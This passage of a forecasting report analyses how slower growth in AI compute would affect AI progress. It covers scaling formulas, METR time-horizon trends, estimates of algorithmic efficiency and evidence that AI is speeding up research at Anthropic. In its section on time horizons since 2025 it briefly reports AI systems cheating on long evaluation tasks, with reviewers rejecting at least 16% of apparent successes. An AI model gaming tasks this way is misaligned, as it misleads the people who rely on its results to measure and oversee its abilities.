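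Growth in total capacity would slow more gradually than growth in sales. Even with flat spending, each year's purchases would be large compared with everything bought before. If annual sales growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold and no chips wore out, total capacity would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Epoch AI likewise argues that a slowdown would not mean a "wall" in 2029.

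One reader of Nesov's post reached a similar result from the supply side. The reader multiplied yearly growth in speed per unit of silicon (1.35), silicon production for AI (1.65) and the share of chips in one training system (1.5), which gives 3.3-fold growth a year. That rate cannot last, because the share cannot rise forever and production has to slow once AI chips fill the existing factories. The reader's long-run estimates of 1.2 for speed and 1.3 for production give about 1.56-fold growth a year. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is some evidence that growth after a slowdown would be about 1.5-fold a year, although both rest on rough guesses about the 2030s.

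Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers existing trends feasible until 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for growth to fall short. Growth could still slow soon after 2030. To keep leading developers' computing power growing fourfold a year after they have used up their headroom, the industry would have to raise spending about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would need to spend over $7 trillion in 2029.

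### Replies to the slowdown argument

Demand for AI gives companies a reason to keep spending. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens people would use at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. AI chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which also suggests that demand exceeded supply. The demand estimate is much less certain than the supply estimate because it relies on token totals from Google and other providers that combine small and large models.

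Revenue has also grown faster than was assumed in the argument for a slowdown. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Their combined revenue of at least $72 billion was still less than a tenth of what hyperscalers planned to spend that year. If it tripled every year, it would match the 2026 level of spending in a little over two years. Growth that fast could postpone the slowdown by several years, but it would not remove the limit, because revenue cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely either.

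A commenter on Nesov's post expected data centres to become 30 to 60% cheaper because Nvidia's profit margins would fall. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut would save less than three of the 22 years.

The slowdown may follow a different pattern from the one Nesov first described. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts the largest practical models at about 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the last, so on this view the growth rate had already peaked by late 2026.

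AI could change this calculation by speeding up chip design, factory construction or the whole economy, but the effect would have to be very large to sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. If spending stayed at a constant share of output and hardware kept improving at today's rate, the economy would have to grow 70% a year. Economic growth of 10% a year, far above anything a rich country sustains today, would raise annual growth in chip sales only from 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold. If spending stayed flat, price-performance would have to double every 9 months to reach 2.5-fold growth, compared with every 21 months now.

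AI can probably speed up chip design before it speeds up production, because design is mostly work on computers. Producing better chips still requires wafers, memory and packaging from factories that take years to build. If AI begins to speed up factory construction only in the 2030s, growth in computing power could slow for several years and then speed up again.

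## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Limits on spending and production suggest that AI computing power will grow more slowly around 2030. The effect on AI progress would depend on whether more compute yields more capable AI, which is the last premise of the forecasting argument. Compute and capability have risen together for years, which supports the premise. But algorithms also improved over those years, and researchers disagree about how much they would keep improving without rapid growth in compute.

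### Why steady progress needs exponential growth

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard formula for how loss falls as training compute C rises:

loss = E + K × C^(−κ)

E is the floor on the loss, which no amount of compute can get below, K is a constant, and κ determines how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. With Lu's value of κ = 0.063, cutting the loss above the floor by 10% takes 5.3 times as much compute. The next 10% cut multiplies the compute by 5.3 again, and halving the loss above the floor takes about 60,000 times as much compute.

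Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. At the recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, each 10% cut takes about a year. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, each cut would take 22 months.

Lu compares the need for repeated efficiency doublings to Moore's law, which also required engineers to keep finding new ones. If a developer uses the same amount of energy every year and energy efficiency doubles every two years, Lu's formula gives a 25% fall in the loss above the floor after ten years. If efficiency never improves, the loss above the floor still falls by 14%, because the developer accumulates ten years of computation.

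Loss measures ability only indirectly, since a model with slightly lower loss may succeed at a task its predecessor always failed. To forecast what AI can do, we need to know how compute relates to performance on tasks.

### A model linking compute to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links AI progress to compute growth. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of software task that the best AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. The measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew exponentially. The paper's model connects the two trends in five steps, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

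1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. The yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E now stands for the compute used in experiments. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.
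3. Dividing by A shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A lags behind, this ratio rises and progress speeds up. If A runs ahead, progress slows down. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. The time horizon grows γ times as fast as effective compute, so its growth rate is γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
5. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. The time horizon then grows at a rate of γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

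Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's. Better algorithms would not offset the slowdown in this model, because they improve only as fast as developers can expand their experiments.

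That conclusion follows from leaving researchers out of step 2. Whitfill and colleagues add researchers in an appendix, using estimates for OpenAI. Human labour gets a weight of about two thirds and experimental compute one third, λ/β is 0.95, and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still enters the model twice, through training and experiments.

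These values also roughly fit the historical record. With γ = 0.454 and compute growing 5-fold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 5.8 months without researchers and 7.6 months with them, compared with the seven months METR measured.

### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

The value of γ comes from a separate check. If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. METR ran its tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than usual, and the researchers inferred the other time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

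A single slope fits all 30 data points well, explaining 90.6% of the variation in time horizon that remains after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). The line flattens somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raises R² to 0.949 and gives the slope of 0.454. By this estimate, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same.

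Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the check decisive, because it covers only two families and some flattening remains after the correction. It also tests only the effect of training compute. The proportional result depends equally on the claim that experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress, and that claim remains an assumption.

### How long the delays could be

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute until 2030, as reported by The Information. In this scenario, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

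The delay is longer at 80% reliability because a system's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon therefore has further to grow before it reaches a month, and more of that growth happens after the slowdown. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. If γ declines as models get larger, as the flattening line suggests, even a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

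The forecast assumes the number of FLOP a dollar buys will keep rising as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. These delays therefore all come from slower growth in spending, and slower progress in chips would lengthen them.

A simpler calculation shows how strongly the result depends on compute growth. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, its logarithmic growth rate is log 2.5 ÷ log 5, or 57%, of what it was. A doubling time of seven months would lengthen in proportion, to 7 ÷ 0.57, or about twelve months. The table repeats the calculation for the growth rates that would follow if spending on chips rose only as fast as the economy.

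| Growth in compute per year | Example | Time horizon doubles every | Time horizon grows tenfold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Training compute since 2020 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | AI chip sales since 2024 | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | Spending grows 3%, chips improve 49% | 28 months | 7.7 years |
| 1.1-fold | Spending grows 3%, only transistors improve | 10 years | 33 years |

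These figures are illustrative, because they use the training compute of leading models as a measure of all research compute and apply the proportional rule far outside its tested range. In the last two rows, the time is eight years if chips keep improving at today's rate and a generation if they gain only from better transistors.

### Time horizons since 2025

Measured time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record but 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of 129 days in the latest fit (95% interval 104 to 158 days) and a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026.

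At the faster pace, AI could reach some milestones before the slowdown. If the time horizon doubled every 129 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach one working month, or about 167 hours, in mid-2027. OpenAI's compute would still be growing quickly then, so the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear.

Nobody can yet confirm that the pace has continued. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test contains too few tasks of that length. Cheating also inflates the results on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

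The acceleration is still hard to explain with a strictly proportional model, because training compute has grown at a steady 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI finds a similar change in its index of AI capabilities. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

One explanation is that developers began training reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This took only a small share of compute at first, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new measurements, expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. On this view, the acceleration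 is a large gain that developers can make only once, like the switch to shorter numbers in AI chips.

The pattern across tests fits this explanation. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up at around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this measure may not have sped up because developers have not focused reinforcement learning on that kind of problem.

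### How far better algorithms depend on scale

A slowdown in compute would matter less if algorithms kept improving. The best-known estimate of their past contribution comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of hundreds of language models. They concluded that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. The compute used for training grew by a factor of about ten million over roughly the same period.

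The two influences are difficult to separate because newer models had both better algorithms and more compute. Whitfill argues that correcting for this overlap could make the total gain about ten times smaller and lower the yearly rate to about 2-fold. The study of time horizons gives a higher rate of 3.5-fold a year, which includes improvements made after the initial training, but its 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

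Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed improvements from a small modern network, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design. Multiplying their separate effects gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for other innovations added less than a further factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

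The researchers found the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

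At 2023 compute levels, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Developers who kept their compute constant would have benefited much less from the same ideas.

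This gives a second reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, researchers find fewer improvements because they can run fewer experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, the improvements they have already found also stop gaining value. However, the experiments used networks with at most 29 million parameters, so reaching the scale of 2023 required a very long extrapolation. They also cover only initial training, not the reasoning methods behind much of the progress since 2024.

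Falling prices provide another estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of running AI models on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to October 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. The programming data were too sparse to establish a trend. On the science tests, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

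Part of this decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for profit. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

Making existing abilities cheaper to use does not produce new ones, though. In the same data, the cost of running the tests on newly released models stayed flat or rose, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Developers spent the savings on more computation to reach higher scores.

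The central estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2-fold to 3.5-fold a year, although they measure different things. All of them come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so none measures how fast algorithms would improve without that growth.

### Automated research on fixed hardware

AI systems could also take over the research that improves algorithms. Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's forecast to include this effect, and the philosopher William MacAskill are among those who argue that it could greatly speed up AI progress even if nobody built more chips.

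*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while its share is small, but once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total will grow at nearly the rate of AI. In AI research this creates a feedback loop, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find further improvements.

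The loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more research labour than the next improvement requires. We can test this roughly with Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI. If experimental compute is fixed and research labour doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, the extra labour keeps research at its old pace until efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^(0.67 × 0.95), or about 1.55. But labour doesn't double again until efficiency has risen by a factor of 2, so progress slows.

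For the loop to continue, each doubling of efficiency would have to roughly triple the amount of research labour. That is possible, because better algorithms can make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. The estimates are rough and come from one company, so the calculation shows what would have to be true for the loop to continue, but not whether it is true. The main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues can't answer that question either, because it assumes there is no such loop.

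The calculation above assumes, perhaps too generously, that labour can make up for missing compute without limit. Critics object that experiments need compute. An AI researcher may write code ten times as fast as a person but still has to wait while a test model trains. If experiments take up half of a project's time, researchers who do the rest ten times as fast finish the project only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace.

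Defenders of the argument reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, stopping failing runs early and learning more from small models. But Gundlach and colleagues' work shows the risk of relying on small models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data that turned out to be wrong, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also looks several times smaller in a small experiment than in a large one. AI researchers without large experiments could therefore overlook the ideas that matter most at scale.

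### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on automated research comes from a METR study inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

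If this is right, progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, contrary to the simplest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model. But the amount of extra labour required suggests that compute still matters a great deal. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that amount in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

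- If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the measured speed-up.
- If labour and experimental compute are equally important to finding better algorithms, the required increase in labour is the square of that number, or 4-fold to 9-fold.
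- Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, the required increase may be about 10-fold.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the last figure. On these estimates, making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of AI progress. Cotra adds that the increase in labour has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because ideas get harder to find. She still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since each better model can speed up research further.

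A lasting twofold speed-up would more than cancel the slowdown in the earlier example, cutting the doubling time from twelve months to six. But AI systems that do research also need chips. If compute grows more slowly, a developer can run fewer of these systems and fewer experiments, and has to divide its chips between the two.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but notes that the public models alone could instead show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

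Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz points out that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help most in judging whether automated research can continue without more compute.

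### What AI researchers think cheaper hardware contributed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. Respondents to one question estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. The inputs were researcher effort, cheaper computing, work on training data, funding and better algorithms.

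Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues conclude that the answers are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress. Individual answers varied widely. Suspiciously many respondents answered that none or all of the progress would have been lost, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

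The wording also favoured hardware. Respondents had to imagine half as much researcher effort, but a fall in computing costs half as large on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold fall would have become a tenfold one. The change to computing costs is much larger, so hardware could rank first even if respondents considered hardware and effort equally important.

The same survey asked respondents to assess the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These researchers know AI well but have no special skill at forecasting. For example, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it solved several within three years.
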